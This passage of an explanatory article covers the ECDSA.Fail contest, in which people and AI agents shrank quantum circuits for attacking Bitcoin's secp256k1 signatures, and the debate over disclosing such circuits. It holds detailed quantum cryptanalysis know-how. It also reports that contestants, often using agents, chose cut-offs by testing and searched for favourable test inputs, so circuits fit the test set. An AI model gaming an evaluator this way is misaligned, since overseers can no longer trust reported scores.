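The same faults would disrupt the Fourier transform at the end of Shor's algorithm, which combines branches in a similar way but with as many as 2⁵¹² pairs (u, v).

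### Test inputs that depend on the circuit

Like Google's tester, the evaluator derives its test inputs from the submitted circuit. It passes the circuit's full list of operations through SHAKE256, a standard hash function that turns any file into a random-looking stream of bits of any length. It uses this stream to draw 9,024 test cases, skips any that fall under the exclusions it checks for, and reports how many it ran.

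The evaluator derives its test inputs from a hash of the circuit, so nobody knows the inputs until the design is final, and anyone who reruns the evaluator on the same circuit gets the same inputs and score. If the inputs had been a fixed public list, a contestant could have designed a circuit that worked for those inputs and failed for most others. A circuit with rare errors might have passed one run and failed the next if each run had used fresh random inputs.

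Even a harmless change to the circuit produced a completely different set of test inputs. The rules also allowed circuits that failed on rare inputs, so contestants could keep making harmless changes until they found a test set that avoided the failures.

### The leaderboard and the starting circuit

Finding a good circuit is much harder than checking one. Long and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest possible number of Toffoli gates for a reversible circuit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Minimising memory, even approximately, is also hard in general. The organisers therefore set up the contest so that people could keep improving on one another's circuits, as they did not expect anyone to compute the best possible design.

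Contestants worked from a shared repository of Rust code. They could edit the circuit themselves or have AI agents do it, but they could not change the evaluator. A command-line tool ran the checks and reported Q, T and the score. When a submission improved on the existing results, the organisers' system added it to the public record with its source code, the contributor's name and the AI model the contributor reported using. Others could adopt the whole design, copy one technique from it, or continue with their own. Contestants could also discuss problems on Slack and Telegram.

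The contest's GitHub account, ecdsafail, is described as "A collaborative effort to build the leanest circuit that breaks ECDSA". This overstates the task, since a contest circuit performs only one of the point additions in a full attack.

Besides the main ranking by Q × T, the contest had separate tracks for the fewest qubits and the fewest Toffoli gates. A design that halves the number of qubits but triples the number of gates has a score 50% worse, yet it may suit a machine that has little memory but can run for a long time. The extra tracks gave contestants a reason to publish such designs. Together, the tracks map a Pareto frontier, the set of known designs that no other known design beats on one count while at least matching on the other.

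The starting circuit used 2,715 logical qubits and an average of 3,960,753 Toffoli gates, for a score of

2,715 × 3,960,753 = 10,753,444,395,

or about 10.75 billion. It performed modular inversion with Kaliski's method, a binary version of Euclid's algorithm that several earlier attack designs had also used. It had nearly twice as many qubits and nearly twice as many gates as Google's low-gate circuit, which made its score about 3.6 times as high. Contestants began well behind Google on this measure, whatever the 80% in Kannan's announcement referred to.

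The repository's history also includes 882 commits, or saved changes, from before the public contest. Long and colleagues later classified the improvements and traced most of the techniques in their classification to this earlier work, so the contest submissions alone don't show where every idea began.

Between the launch and the data cutoff on 26 July, the contest's servers recorded 826 submissions, about 14 a day. They accepted 412 and rejected 253, and the other 161 failed. The records include qubit and gate counts for 576 submissions. Although about half of the submissions were accepted, that share is a poor measure of how often ideas worked, because contestants tried many designs on their own computers and never submitted them. Long and colleagues therefore do not use the records to estimate a success rate per attempt or to compare the productivity of different people and tools.

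## June 2026: an open design matches Google's withheld circuit

### Packing the old inversion into less memory

Long and colleagues divide the contest up to 26 July into three phases, according to how the leading circuits performed modular inversion. In the first phase, contestants kept Kaliski's method from the starting circuit but reduced the number of qubits by 26%, from 2,715 to about 2,002.

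Contestants kept the record that Kaliski's method makes of each round and reduced the memory used for everything else. Because Q measures only peak memory use, they packed scratch values more tightly at the peak. They also cleared some intermediate results and recomputed them later, and shortened the time between computing a value and using it.

These changes kept the circuit's method of division. A larger reduction came from a different method, which an outside researcher described in a paper just after the contest opened.

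### Schrottenloher's two circuits

André Schrottenloher works at Inria, a French public research institute for computing. On 1 June, two days after the contest opened, he submitted his paper to the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers post work before formal publication. The paper describes two circuits for point addition on secp256k1, one designed to use fewer qubits and the other fewer gates.

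| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, low-qubit | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 3.17 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-qubit | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, low-gate | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, low-gate | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.70 billion |

Schrottenloher's circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's limits and about 11% fewer Toffoli gates. Google's real gate counts may be somewhat below its limits, so the true reduction in gates could be smaller. Schrottenloher's summary gives a range of 6.5% to 10%.

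The table leaves out the lookups that windowed addition requires. Long and colleagues count them for Schrottenloher's circuits but not for Google's, which makes the products look almost equal. If lookups are counted for both, the usual formula with 28 additions gives about 58 million Toffoli gates for a full attack with Schrottenloher's low-gate circuit and 64 million with Google's. For the low-qubit circuits, the totals are about 72 million and 81 million, respectively.

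Like Google's circuits, these occasionally give a wrong answer. Schrottenloher sets a fixed limit of about 400 rounds for a calculation that takes about 362 on average, and a few inputs need more than the limit. He also compares large numbers using only their top 40 to 50 bits, which are almost always enough to tell which number is larger. Both circuits succeeded on 10,000 random inputs, and he gives their failure rate as at most 2⁻¹³·³, or about 1 in 10,000.

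That bound is a little optimistic, because a circuit that failed once in 10,000 inputs would pass 10,000 tests more than a third of the time. The tests make a failure rate above about 1 in 3,300 unlikely. Even at that rate, the 28 additions in a full attack would add less than one percentage point to its chance of failing.

The gate counts also depend on Bitcoin's choice of prime, p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977. When a sum grows too large, the circuit can subtract p by dropping the top bit, worth 2²⁵⁶, and adding 2³² + 977, a much smaller number that mostly affects the lowest bits. Schrottenloher's versions for an arbitrary 256-bit prime need the same number of qubits but about 50% more Toffoli gates.

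Schrottenloher also published his code, which anyone can use to build the circuits and run them on random inputs. To save time, the simulation treats each exact addition or comparison as a single step instead of running its individual gates. His tests were therefore less detailed than Google's, whose tester simulated the hidden circuits gate by gate.

### Dividing by record and replay

In both circuits, about 90% of the gates perform the two division-like steps of point addition. Unlike earlier designs, Schrottenloher's circuits never compute the inverse as a separate number.

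To divide by x modulo a prime p, the circuit starts with the pair p and x and shrinks it in rounds. If the second number is odd, the circuit first swaps the two if the second is smaller, then subtracts the first from the second, which makes the second even. In every round, the circuit then halves the second number. The pair eventually reaches 1 and 0, and the circuit stores whether it swapped and whether it subtracted in each round.

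It then applies the stored decisions to a second pair, 0 and the number to be divided. This time it works modulo p. The table shows the whole process for dividing 1 by 3 modulo 17.

| Round | Stored decision | Recording | Replay modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 17, 3 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Swap and subtract | 3, 7 | 1, 8 |
| 2 | Subtract | 3, 2 | 1, 12 |
| 3 | Halve only | 3, 1 | 1, 6 |
| 4 | Swap and subtract | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
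| 5 | Subtract | 1, 0 | 6, 0 |

In the second round of the replay, for example, 8 − 1 leaves 7. Because 7 is odd, the circuit can halve it modulo 17 by first adding 17 to get 24, then dividing by 2 to get 12. The replay ends with 6, which is also the toy sum's answer for 1 divided by 3.

The method works because swapping, subtracting and halving all preserve scale, so multiplying both starting numbers by c also multiplies both final numbers by c. Modulo 17, the recorded pair (17, 3) is the same as (0, 3), and the decisions turn it into (1, 0). The same decisions therefore turn (0, 3c) into (c, 0), which divides 3c by 3 for any c.

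Running the replay backwards turns (6, 0) into (0, 1), where 1 is the product of 6 and 3 modulo 17. The in-place version of the toy sum needed this multiplication for its second division-like step, so one mechanism handles both steps without a separate inverse or multiplication.

Afterwards the circuit runs the recording backwards to recover x and clear the stored decisions. Earlier circuits for binary inversion had to run the whole procedure twice, including the part that builds the inverse, but this one runs only the recording twice. The recording also uses fewer gates than the replay, 36% of the total in the low-qubit circuit compared with 54%. It uses ordinary arithmetic on shrinking numbers, while the replay uses full-size numbers modulo p.

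### Where the memory goes

Trail of Bits had wondered how a circuit with 1,175 qubits could have room for the long record that binary inversion leaves. Schrottenloher's design suggests an answer. As the two numbers shrink, the circuit reuses their freed qubits for the growing record. The pair always ends as 1 and 0, so it needs no memory by then. The circuit doesn't have to store x either, because it can recover x from the record.

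Each round has three possible outcomes: halve only, subtract and halve, or swap, subtract and halve. Three rounds have 27 possible combinations of outcomes, which fit into five qubits because five bits can represent 32 values. At that rate, 400 rounds take about 667 qubits. The replay needs another 512 for its pair of 256-bit numbers. Together these account for about 1,179 of the low-qubit circuit's 1,192 qubits.

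The low-gate circuit uses 254 more qubits than the low-qubit circuit. The extra qubits let it use the adder with fewer Toffoli gates during the replay, which needs about one spare qubit per bit. Google's two circuits differ by 250 qubits, which Schrottenloher attributes to the same choice of adder. Although Google withheld its circuits, the totals it published were consistent with a particular design.

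### The method's origin at Google

Google researchers had publicly described the method five months before their own group withheld its circuits. Khattar, Shutty and colleagues (2025) described it in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* while working on a different problem. They wanted a task that a quantum computer could do much faster than an ordinary one and whose answer an ordinary computer could check.

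Their task was to find a polynomial whose values fall within as many of a list of allowed sets as possible. The quantum algorithm they used, Decoded Quantum Interferometry (DQI), turns this into correcting errors in a coded message. The correction uses Euclid's algorithm, applied to polynomials instead of whole numbers.

Khattar and colleagues called the stored list of decisions a Dialog and presented it as another way to write a number or polynomial. Ordinary binary notation is also a list of instructions. To read 101, one starts at 0 and doubles at each digit, adding 1 if the digit is 1, which gives 1, 2 and 5. A Dialog lists different operations, which lead back from (1, 0) to the original pair. These operations preserve scale, whereas adding 1 does not, so a circuit can apply a Dialog directly to another number to multiply or divide it.

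The paper's November 2026 revision credits Gidney with the idea. It also explains that, with this method, designers no longer have to choose between Proos and Zalka's version of Euclid's algorithm, which saves memory, and the binary versions, which save gates but leave a record. Designers had treated that record as waste to be cleared, but the new method uses it to do the division.

Schrottenloher credits the two main ideas of his division method to Khattar and colleagues and adapts them from polynomials to whole numbers. His earlier design with Clémence Chevignard and Pierre-Alain Fouque, which uses very few qubits but more than 100 billion gates, has a similar record in one calculation, where the numbers shrink at the same rate and the same number of bits is stored per round.

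Gidney confirmed on the day the paper appeared that Google's withheld circuits used the same key ideas, with slightly different details. Khattar and colleagues likewise state in their November revision that Google's circuits had adapted the Dialog to whole numbers.

### From 2,002 qubits to 1,168

In the contest's second phase, contestants replaced Kaliski's method with record-and-replay inversion. The number of qubits fell 42%, from about 2,002 to 1,168. According to Long and colleagues, submissions using the new method appeared only after Schrottenloher's paper, although the paper by Khattar and colleagues had been public since October.

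The circuits now used fewer qubits than either of Google's, but their task was easier because the contest supplied the added point as ordinary numbers. They still copied the point's coordinates into qubits, and at 1,168 qubits those copies had become one of the main remaining contributors to peak qubit use.

### The argument over disclosure

Google researchers Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, reported that they had consulted the US government, and urged other teams to follow their example by publishing zero-knowledge proofs instead of attack details. Schrottenloher published a full design two months later.

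The case for withholding the circuit depends on how soon a suitable quantum computer might exist. Gidney thinks there is more than a 10% chance, though not more than 50%, that one could exist within years, and people responsible for security have to plan for a 10% chance of disaster. If the machine came early, some companies would still be using vulnerable signatures. Gidney says hardware companies in particular are likely to be late in replacing them. A published circuit might then help attackers more than defenders, so Google compromised by publishing a zero-knowledge proof instead of the circuit.

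Google's plan reminded the computer scientist Scott Aaronson of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. In 1940 they calculated how much uranium-235 a chain reaction would need but did not publish the answer, although physicists had been publishing openly on fission only a year before. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson asked whether quantum computing was about to make a similar move from open publication to secrecy.

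The comparison is imperfect because Frisch and Peierls kept the number secret. Google published its number and withheld the method, so other researchers knew what was achievable. In early April, Aaronson suspected that this would soon lead other groups to a smaller circuit. He also reported that the cryptographers and security researchers he most respected strongly disagreed with withholding such work. They told him that their field had decades of experience with the question, and "the answer is that you publish".

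Gidney had helped produce Google's proofs and came to agree with them. His post describes the zero-knowledge approach as an experiment he was happy to try, and he had not expected the secret to last the year. The immediate reason was the earlier DQI paper. Quantum circuits for different purposes use the same adders, multipliers and table lookups, so hiding an improvement in one means hiding it in all of them. Google had already published the improved multiplication, and Gidney says the group knew that a reader of its earlier papers could work out the rest. Schrottenloher's circuits also use adders that Gidney had published.

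Gidney expects such proofs to fail even without such a leak, because they attract more people to the problem and show them that a solution exists. He cites the mathematician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. A commenter on Aaronson's post gave an example from cryptography. In 2017, researchers announced an attack on a conventional cryptographic system without giving the details, and someone else reconstructed it within a week.

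He also points out that a proof identifies the people who know the secret. Someone who wanted the circuit could threaten or torture them, which security researchers call rubber-hose cryptanalysis. Gidney thinks it would be "idiotic" to publish such a proof if quantum computers able to carry out the attack already existed. He concludes that "we should just publish openly."

His arguments about attention and about knowing that a solution exists apply to any announced estimate, with or without a proof. Google could have avoided both effects only by staying silent, which had its own risks. The speed of Schrottenloher's success is weaker evidence because Google had published the main idea in advance, so it doesn't show how long a circuit that depended on an unpublished idea would stay secret. But Google said it was delaying because blockchains need years to replace their signatures, and two months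 made no difference to that.

Schrottenloher considers a full discussion of Google's arguments outside the scope of his paper, and follows earlier work in making the result fully reproducible. In *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), the security consultant Marin Ivezic argues that organisations planning to replace their cryptography need estimates they can check, and that they now have them. Ivezic's company sells advice on that work, but the point is sound. After the forged proof in April, confidence in Google's figures depended on its tester having no remaining errors. A second design that is open to inspection and needs similar resources supports those figures independently of the tester.

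Openness sped up work on the attack, as Google's group had feared. Long and colleagues report that once Schrottenloher had connected the method to elliptic curves, the contestants' AI agents quickly implemented and refined it. An attacker could have done the same but would have had no quantum computer to run it on, while defenders could use the lower estimate immediately.

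## June to September 2026: how contestants lowered the score

### A new start from TrailMix

At the end of the contest's second phase, the leading circuit used record-and-replay inversion and 1,168 qubits. The third phase began when contestants replaced it with a circuit derived from TrailMix, an open collection of point-addition circuits and testing tools. Trail of Bits' *Quantum reversible EC point-addition for secp256k1* describes five circuits, each of which adds a known point to a quantum one, as in the contest.

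| TrailMix circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Record and replay, fewer qubits | 1,173 | 2.48 million |
| The same with grouped steps | 1,169 | 2.09 million |
| Record and replay, fewer gates | 1,416 | 2.03 million |
| The same with grouped steps | 1,412 | 1.90 million |
| Proos and Zalka's Euclidean method | 1,050 | 32.3 million |

The first four circuits follow Schrottenloher's design. The fifth is a working version of the 2003 approach, which needs fewer qubits but many more gates. Contestants used the grouped steps in the main ranking and the fifth circuit in the track for the fewest qubits.

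TrailMix also includes tools for finding mistakes. Its simulator stores each qubit as a 64-bit word, with one bit for each of 64 test cases, so a single instruction on an ordinary processor can apply a gate in all 64 cases. Another tool tries to prove that a scratch qubit is 0 before the program releases it. When a test fails, a debugger can step backwards through the circuit to the operation that caused the fault.

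The third phase opened at 1,167 qubits. By the data cutoff on 26 July, contestants had reached 1,151 qubits and 1,299,453 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1,495,670,403. This was the first score below half of Google's best. The leading circuit used 38% fewer gates and 1.5% fewer qubits than TrailMix's 1,169-qubit circuit.

### Grouping the Euclidean steps

Every round of Schrottenloher's inversion ends by halving a number. If the result is still even, the next round only has to halve it again, but that round still contains a full comparison, swap and subtraction for the other branches of the superposition.

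The grouped version, which Long and colleagues call Jump-2, allows up to two halvings before the next comparison. The earlier example of dividing by 3 modulo 17 shows the difference. The ungrouped recording takes five rounds:

(17, 3) → (3, 7) → (3, 2) → (3, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0)

The grouped recording takes four:

(17, 3) → (3, 14) → (3, 4) → (1, 2) → (1, 0)

Each step now ends with the subtraction, and the halving that followed it moves to the start of the next step. In the third step, for example, the circuit halves 4 twice to get 1, then swaps and subtracts to turn (3, 1) into (1, 2). The operations happen in the same order as before, so the division gives the same answer.

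About half the time, the number is still even after the first halving, so a grouped step replaces about one and a half ordinary rounds. The contest's leading circuit has 261 grouped steps, compared with about 400 rounds in Schrottenloher's design. Fewer steps mean fewer subtractions during the recording and fewer full-size modular additions during the replay. Grouping lowers the Toffoli count by 16% in the circuit with fewer qubits and by 6% in the one with fewer gates, according to Trail of Bits.

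Long and colleagues tested two fixed step counts on ten million inputs. The calculation was unfinished for about 28 in 100,000 inputs after 258 steps, and for only about 3 in 100,000 after 261. The three extra steps made the calculation about 1% longer and removed about nine-tenths of these failures.

### Three decisions in seven qubits

Grouping makes the record of each step longer. The circuit has to store whether it halved a second time, whether it subtracted and whether it swapped. Storing each answer in its own qubit would take three qubits per step, or 783 for 261 steps.

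Three qubits can represent eight combinations, but only five can occur. If the circuit skips the second halving, the number must be odd, so the circuit has to subtract, with or without a swap. If it halves a second time, it may then do nothing more, subtract, or swap and subtract.

The circuit can therefore number the outcomes from 0 to 4 and treat the outcomes of three consecutive steps as the digits of a base-5 number. For instance, outcomes 2, 0 and 4 become 2 + 0 × 5 + 4 × 25 = 102. Three digits have 5³ = 125 combinations, which fit into seven qubits because seven bits can represent 128 values. The packing is reversible and leaves the other two of the nine original qubits at 0, so the circuit can reuse them.

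The first step has only four possible outcomes, which fit into two qubits. The next 258 steps form 86 groups of three, and the last two steps share five qubits. The whole record takes

2 + 86 × 7 + 5 = 609 qubits,

which is 174 fewer than without packing and about 58 fewer than Schrottenloher's packed record. Grouping uses more memory per step but makes the record shorter overall.

During the replay, the circuit unpacks one group at a time, applies its decisions and clears them. The full record and the replay's 512 qubits together use 1,121 of the leading circuit's 1,151 qubits.

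Both techniques were already in TrailMix. Contestants combined them with tighter memory use and cheaper arithmetic elsewhere in the circuit.

### Loading the known point only when needed

The copies of the known point A's coordinates had helped keep the peak at 1,168 qubits, but the circuit did not use them during either division-like step. It needs A only to subtract the coordinates at the start, add three times the x-coordinate in the middle, and recover the final coordinates at the end.

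In the third phase, contestants' circuits loaded each value just before using it and cleared it straight afterwards. Loading and clearing take no Toffoli gates, because A's coordinates are ordinary numbers and the circuit only has to flip the right qubits. An ordinary computer also calculates three times the x-coordinate in advance, so the circuit can add it as a single value.

The first circuit to do this used 1,167 qubits, only one fewer than before. But once the copies were gone from the peak, savings elsewhere could lower the qubit count further.

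### Squaring with fewer products

Between the two division-like steps, the circuit squares the slope and subtracts the result from one of its registers. Contestants made the squaring more efficient with Karatsuba's method, a standard way to multiply long numbers by splitting them in half.

Squaring 47 this way starts with the squares of 4, 7 and their sum, 11, which are 16, 49 and 121. Subtracting 16 and 49 from 121 leaves 56, which is twice 4 × 7. The answer is 1,600 + 560 + 49 = 2,209. The method replaces the multiplication of 4 by 7 with the square of 11, and squaring needs fewer gates than general multiplication.

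Squares are cheaper because of their symmetry. Multiplying a bit by itself leaves it unchanged, so it takes no Toffoli gate. Multiplying the third bit by the eighth gives the same result as multiplying the eighth by the third, so the circuit has to compute each pair only once. A direct square of a 256-bit number has 256 × 255 / 2 = 32,640 such pairs. Karatsuba's method uses two 128-bit squares and one 129-bit square, because the sum of the halves can be one bit longer. They have

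8,128 + 8,128 + 8,256 = 24,512 pairs,

about 25% fewer.

The circuit also avoids storing the full square, which would take 512 qubits. It computes one of the three smaller squares, applies it to the destination register at the appropriate positions, and clears it before starting the next. Bitcoin's prime also lets the circuit reduce an oversized result with a few shifts and additions.

A saving of 8,128 products is small compared with the circuit's 1.3 million Toffoli gates, most of which are in the two division-like steps.

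### A census of 400 changes

Long and colleagues sorted 400 accepted changes from the public contest up to 18 July by type, assigning each to one category. They compared the code before and after each change because contributors' descriptions were often incomplete or misleading.

| Main change | Number |
|---|---|
| Removing redundant work | 244 |
| Using scratch memory more efficiently | 50 |
| Clearing scratch qubits by measurement | 22 |
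| Using values known in advance | 19 |
| Substituting a cheaper operation | 14 |
| Merging neighbouring operations | 12 |
| Processing several bits or rounds together | 8 |
| Packing the record | 7 |
| Replacing an algorithm | 2 |
| Searching for favourable test inputs | 19 |
| No material change | 3 |

Of the 244 changes that removed redundant work, 149 reduced the number of bits used in comparisons or other arithmetic. Another 37 adjusted the number of rounds or some other threshold, 37 shortened the handling of carries and remainders, and 21 deleted gates that had no effect or cancelled each other out.

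Some of the operations contestants removed were redundant. For example, if a number is always below 2²⁰⁰, its top 56 bits are always 0 and the circuit can safely ignore them. But contestants also removed operations that matter only for rare inputs, and they chose some of the cut-offs by testing. Long and colleagues classify those changes as approximations that fit the test set.

The 19 changes that used values known in advance mostly relied on A being an ordinary point. When a circuit multiplies by a known number, it can skip the addition for every bit that is 0. In one multiplier, this reduced the average number of Toffoli gates by 781,584, from 55.3 million to 54.5 million. The saving depends on the contest's rules and would not apply to windowed addition.

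The counts show how often contestants made each kind of change, not how much each kind lowered the score. The starting circuit's score was 7.19 times the score at the data cutoff. Equal percentage reductions from the 412 submissions accepted by then would have been about half a per cent each, but the score fell in a few large steps, with long plateaus and small gains in between. Long and colleagues associate several of the large falls with uncommon kinds of change, including grouped steps, merged operations and clearing by measurement.

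The larger changes also made more small ones possible. A new inversion method had its own comparisons to shorten and scratch registers to share, and contestants could make dozens of these adjustments for each new method. The contributions of the two categories are therefore hard to separate, and the census does not divide the total improvement between them.

It also leaves out the 882 changes from before the public contest, and a submission that combined several techniques counts towards only one category.

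### Fewer than 1,000 qubits

In the fewest-qubits track, contestants started from TrailMix's 1,050-qubit circuit.

| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrailMix | 1,050 | 32.3 million | 34 billion |
| First contest circuit below 1,000 | 980 | 28.8 million | 28 billion |
| Before register sharing was extended | 947 | 61.9 million | 59 billion |
| After it was extended | 851 | 464.5 million | 395 billion |
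| Fewest qubits at the data cutoff | 825 | 489.2 million | 404 billion |

The step to 980 qubits also reduced the number of gates. Contestants set tighter limits on each number's length at each stage, stored shorter counters, and removed a register that held one of the known coordinates.

Contestants made the next large reduction in qubits by using a new inversion circuit. It stores two numbers in a shared register, a design that Han Luo and colleagues had published in April in *Space-Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Resource Estimation*.

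To find the inverse of 5 modulo 13, Euclid's algorithm divides 13 by 5, leaving 3, then 5 by 3, leaving 2, then 3 by 2, leaving 1. The extended version also records a multiplier that turns 5 into each remainder. Modulo 13, −2 × 5 is 3, 3 × 5 is 2, and −5 × 5 is 1. The last multiplier, −5, is the same as 8 modulo 13, so the inverse is 8.

The circuit has to store two neighbouring remainders and their two multipliers at every stage. Ignoring the signs, and multiplying each remainder by the other one's multiplier, gives

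5 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 13

3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13

2 × 5 + 1 × 3 = 13

The total is always 13, so neither product can exceed it, and a long remainder is always paired with a short multiplier. For a 256-bit prime, the remainders, the multipliers and the quotient of the current division all fit into two registers of 259 qubits each.

The contest's 825-qubit circuit has those two registers, another 257 qubits for the second coordinate, 37 for lengths, positions and other bookkeeping, and 13 for temporary work:

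259 + 259 + 257 + 37 + 13 = 825.

It keeps no long record for a later replay. It computes the inverse, uses it, and runs the inversion backwards to clear the memory.

To get from 851 to 825 qubits, contestants found more ways to reuse idle qubits. For example, the unused top bits of a number can hold the carries for a nearby addition, as long as the circuit restores them in time. To save the last qubit, contestants removed one bit of a length counter and reconstructed its effect wherever the circuit used it. The 825-qubit circuit has 9.8 million more Toffoli gates than the 826-qubit one. That increase is over seven times the total number of Toffoli gates in the main ranking's leading circuit.

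A later submission reached 813 qubits. At the data cutoff, a wide gap separated these circuits from the ones in the main ranking. The nearest designs on either side had 980 qubits with 28.8 million gates and 1,133 qubits with 1.46 million. Long and colleagues suggested that the gap might reflect the difference between the two inversion methods rather than a fundamental limit. That now looks right, since *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) describes an 893-qubit circuit from October that stays within Google's gate limit.

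### The 835-qubit design

In mid-July, while the contest was running, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced their April figure from 1,333 logical qubits to 835 in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition*. The new design has three 256-qubit registers and 67 other qubits.

Part of the saving comes from reusing a register in the middle of a division. To divide y by x, the circuit inverts x and writes the quotient into a third register. It then has to run the inversion backwards to clear its working memory. This requires an empty register, but x, y and the quotient occupy all three. Multiplying the quotient by x would recover y, so the circuit measures the register containing y, resets it to 0 and uses it as workspace. The measurement flips the signs of some branches, so the circuit later recomputes y, corrects the signs and clears y again.

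Luo and colleagues designed their circuit to give the right answer for every valid input. Proos and Zalka's limit on the number of steps was too low for some inputs. Luo and colleagues proved one that holds in every case, 1,620 steps for a 256-bit prime. The contest's low-qubit circuits use some limits that contestants checked only on test inputs.

Luo and colleagues' 835-qubit design also uses far fewer gates. The leading term of their formula for one addition is 1,051n² Toffoli gates, where n is the length of the prime in bits, which gives about 69 million for Bitcoin's curve. The contest's 825-qubit circuit uses about seven times as many, even though its task is slightly easier because it does not need a qubit to turn the addition on or off. The 835-qubit design therefore looks more useful for an actual attack, despite needing ten more qubits.

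Either would need far more gates than the designs with around 1,200 qubits. Luo and colleagues estimate about 2 billion Toffoli gates for a full attack, compared with about 81 million for Google's low-qubit circuit. According to Ivezic's *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026), Gidney had expected such a design to need "100x more Toffolis than they achieved" and noted that Luo's group had managed this without approximate arithmetic.

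Ivezic also corrects one of the paper's comparisons. Luo and colleagues give the previous record as 1,098 qubits, from the design by Chevignard and colleagues, but that figure is for a 224-bit curve. The abstract of the earlier paper had mistakenly swapped it with the figure for a 256-bit curve, 1,193. The 1,100 qubits that Google's white paper gives for the same design probably comes from the same error. The new design therefore uses about 29% fewer qubits than the lowest figure published before it, Google's 1,175.

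### The ping-pong design

After the data cutoff, a new submission to the main ranking replaced the grouped steps and their packed record with a different way to run Euclid's algorithm. The earlier circuits had to compare two long numbers in each step to decide whether to swap them. A reversible comparison involves many bits and produces a result that controls the swap and that the circuit must later clear.

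The "ping-pong" design avoids the comparison and the swap. It keeps both numbers odd and updates them in turn, starting with the second. Each update replaces one number with half the sum or half the difference of the two, and the choice depends only on the two lowest bits of each.

Those bits give a number's remainder when divided by 4, which is always 1 or 3 for an odd number. If the two remainders are equal, the sum of the numbers is even but not divisible by 4. If the remainders differ, the same is true of the difference between the numbers. Halving the result therefore gives another odd number, so the next round can work the same way.

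Long and colleagues illustrate this with the inverse of 5 modulo 13. The recording starts with 13 and 5. The replay applies the same additions and subtractions to 0 and 1 modulo 13, where halving a number means multiplying it by 7.

| Round | Stored decision | Recording | Replay modulo 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 13, 5 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | Add | 13, 9 | 0, 7 |
| 2 | Add | 11, 9 | 10, 7 |
| 3 | Subtract | 11, −1 | 10, 5 |
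| 4 | Add | 5, −1 | 1, 5 |
| 5 | Subtract | 5, −3 | 1, 2 |
| 6 | Add | 1, −3 | 8, 2 |
| 7 | Add | 1, −1 | 8, 5 |

In the first round, 13 and 5 both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, so the circuit adds them and halves the total to get 9. In the third, 9 leaves a remainder of 1 and 11 leaves 3, so the circuit subtracts 11 from 9 and halves the result to get −1. A round can make a number larger, as the first does, but both numbers eventually become 1 or −1.

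In every row, multiplying a number in the replay by 5 gives the corresponding number in the recording, modulo 13. The final 1 in the recording therefore corresponds to 8 in the replay, which is the inverse of 5. The other result, 5, is the same answer with its sign reversed, because −8 equals 5 modulo 13. If the replay starts with 0 and some other number y, it gives y divided by 5 directly.

If the divisor is even, the circuit first subtracts Bitcoin's 256-bit prime to make the divisor odd. It then runs 704 rounds, the number used for this prime. Inputs can safely finish early because further rounds leave both numbers at 1 or −1.

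Each round uses one qubit to record whether the circuit added or subtracted. The full record takes 704 qubits, 95 more than the packed record of the grouped steps, but the replay is simpler because each round has only two possible actions and always updates the expected number.

| | Circuit it was built from | Ping-pong circuit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubits | 1,150 | 1,321 | +14.9% |
| Toffoli gates | 1,284,776 | 952,707 | −25.8% |
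| Score | 1.477 billion | 1.259 billion | −14.8% |

This was the first contest circuit with fewer than a million Toffoli gates. Its score was 15.9% below the best at the data cutoff, a reduction more than 30 times the average for an accepted submission. Contestants had spent most of the third phase removing 16 qubits, but the lower score came from using 170 more qubits than the 26 July leader.

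## What the AI agents did and what people did

A contestant working with AI agents produced the ping-pong design, and contestants made many of the other improvements the same way. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor and a testing program, and keeps notes between steps. It can change a circuit, test it, and use the result to choose its next change. Long and colleagues use "autoresearch" to mean research in which people supervise agents that repeatedly propose, build and test ideas. They call the contest "open autoresearch" because anyone could join and contestants published their improvements for others to build on.

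### From FunSearch to ECDSA.Fail

Language models often produce plausible but wrong answers, which limits their use in research. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by pairing a language model with an evaluator, a program that scores whatever the model proposes. In this system, called FunSearch, the model writes short programs and builds on those that score well. FunSearch improved on the best known results for some important mathematical problems. Long and colleagues place AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from 2025, in the same line of work.

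In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a much smaller system that runs on a single graphics processor. According to Garry's List, a person writes instructions in plain text, and the agent edits the code that trains a small language model. The agent trains the model for exactly five minutes, checks the score, and keeps or discards the change. It can repeat this all night without supervision. The company Hyperspace AI soon ran the same loop over a peer-to-peer network so that agents on different computers could share their experiments.

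According to Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026), a digest of social-media posts, the contestant JT Rose described the organisers' early work on the circuit as a multiplayer version of Karpathy's autoresearch. The digest also reports that Justin Drake, one of the organisers, said Google's tester had turned out to be an ideal reward function for AI (a score that an AI can work to improve). The tester scored circuits automatically, so an agent could find out whether a change had helped without asking an expert.

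Most parts of the challenge therefore had precedents. Even the public leaderboard resembled earlier ones, such as the one where players of the puzzle game Opus Magnum post efficient solutions for others to beat. In ECDSA.Fail, more than 100 people ran their own agents, with whichever models and methods they liked, and shared only the evaluator, the code repository and the leaderboard. Long and colleagues consider it among the first large projects of this kind. Contestants also used general-purpose coding agents, whereas AlphaTensor-Quantum, an earlier AI system for optimising quantum circuits, used a model trained specially for the task.

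### A typical working cycle

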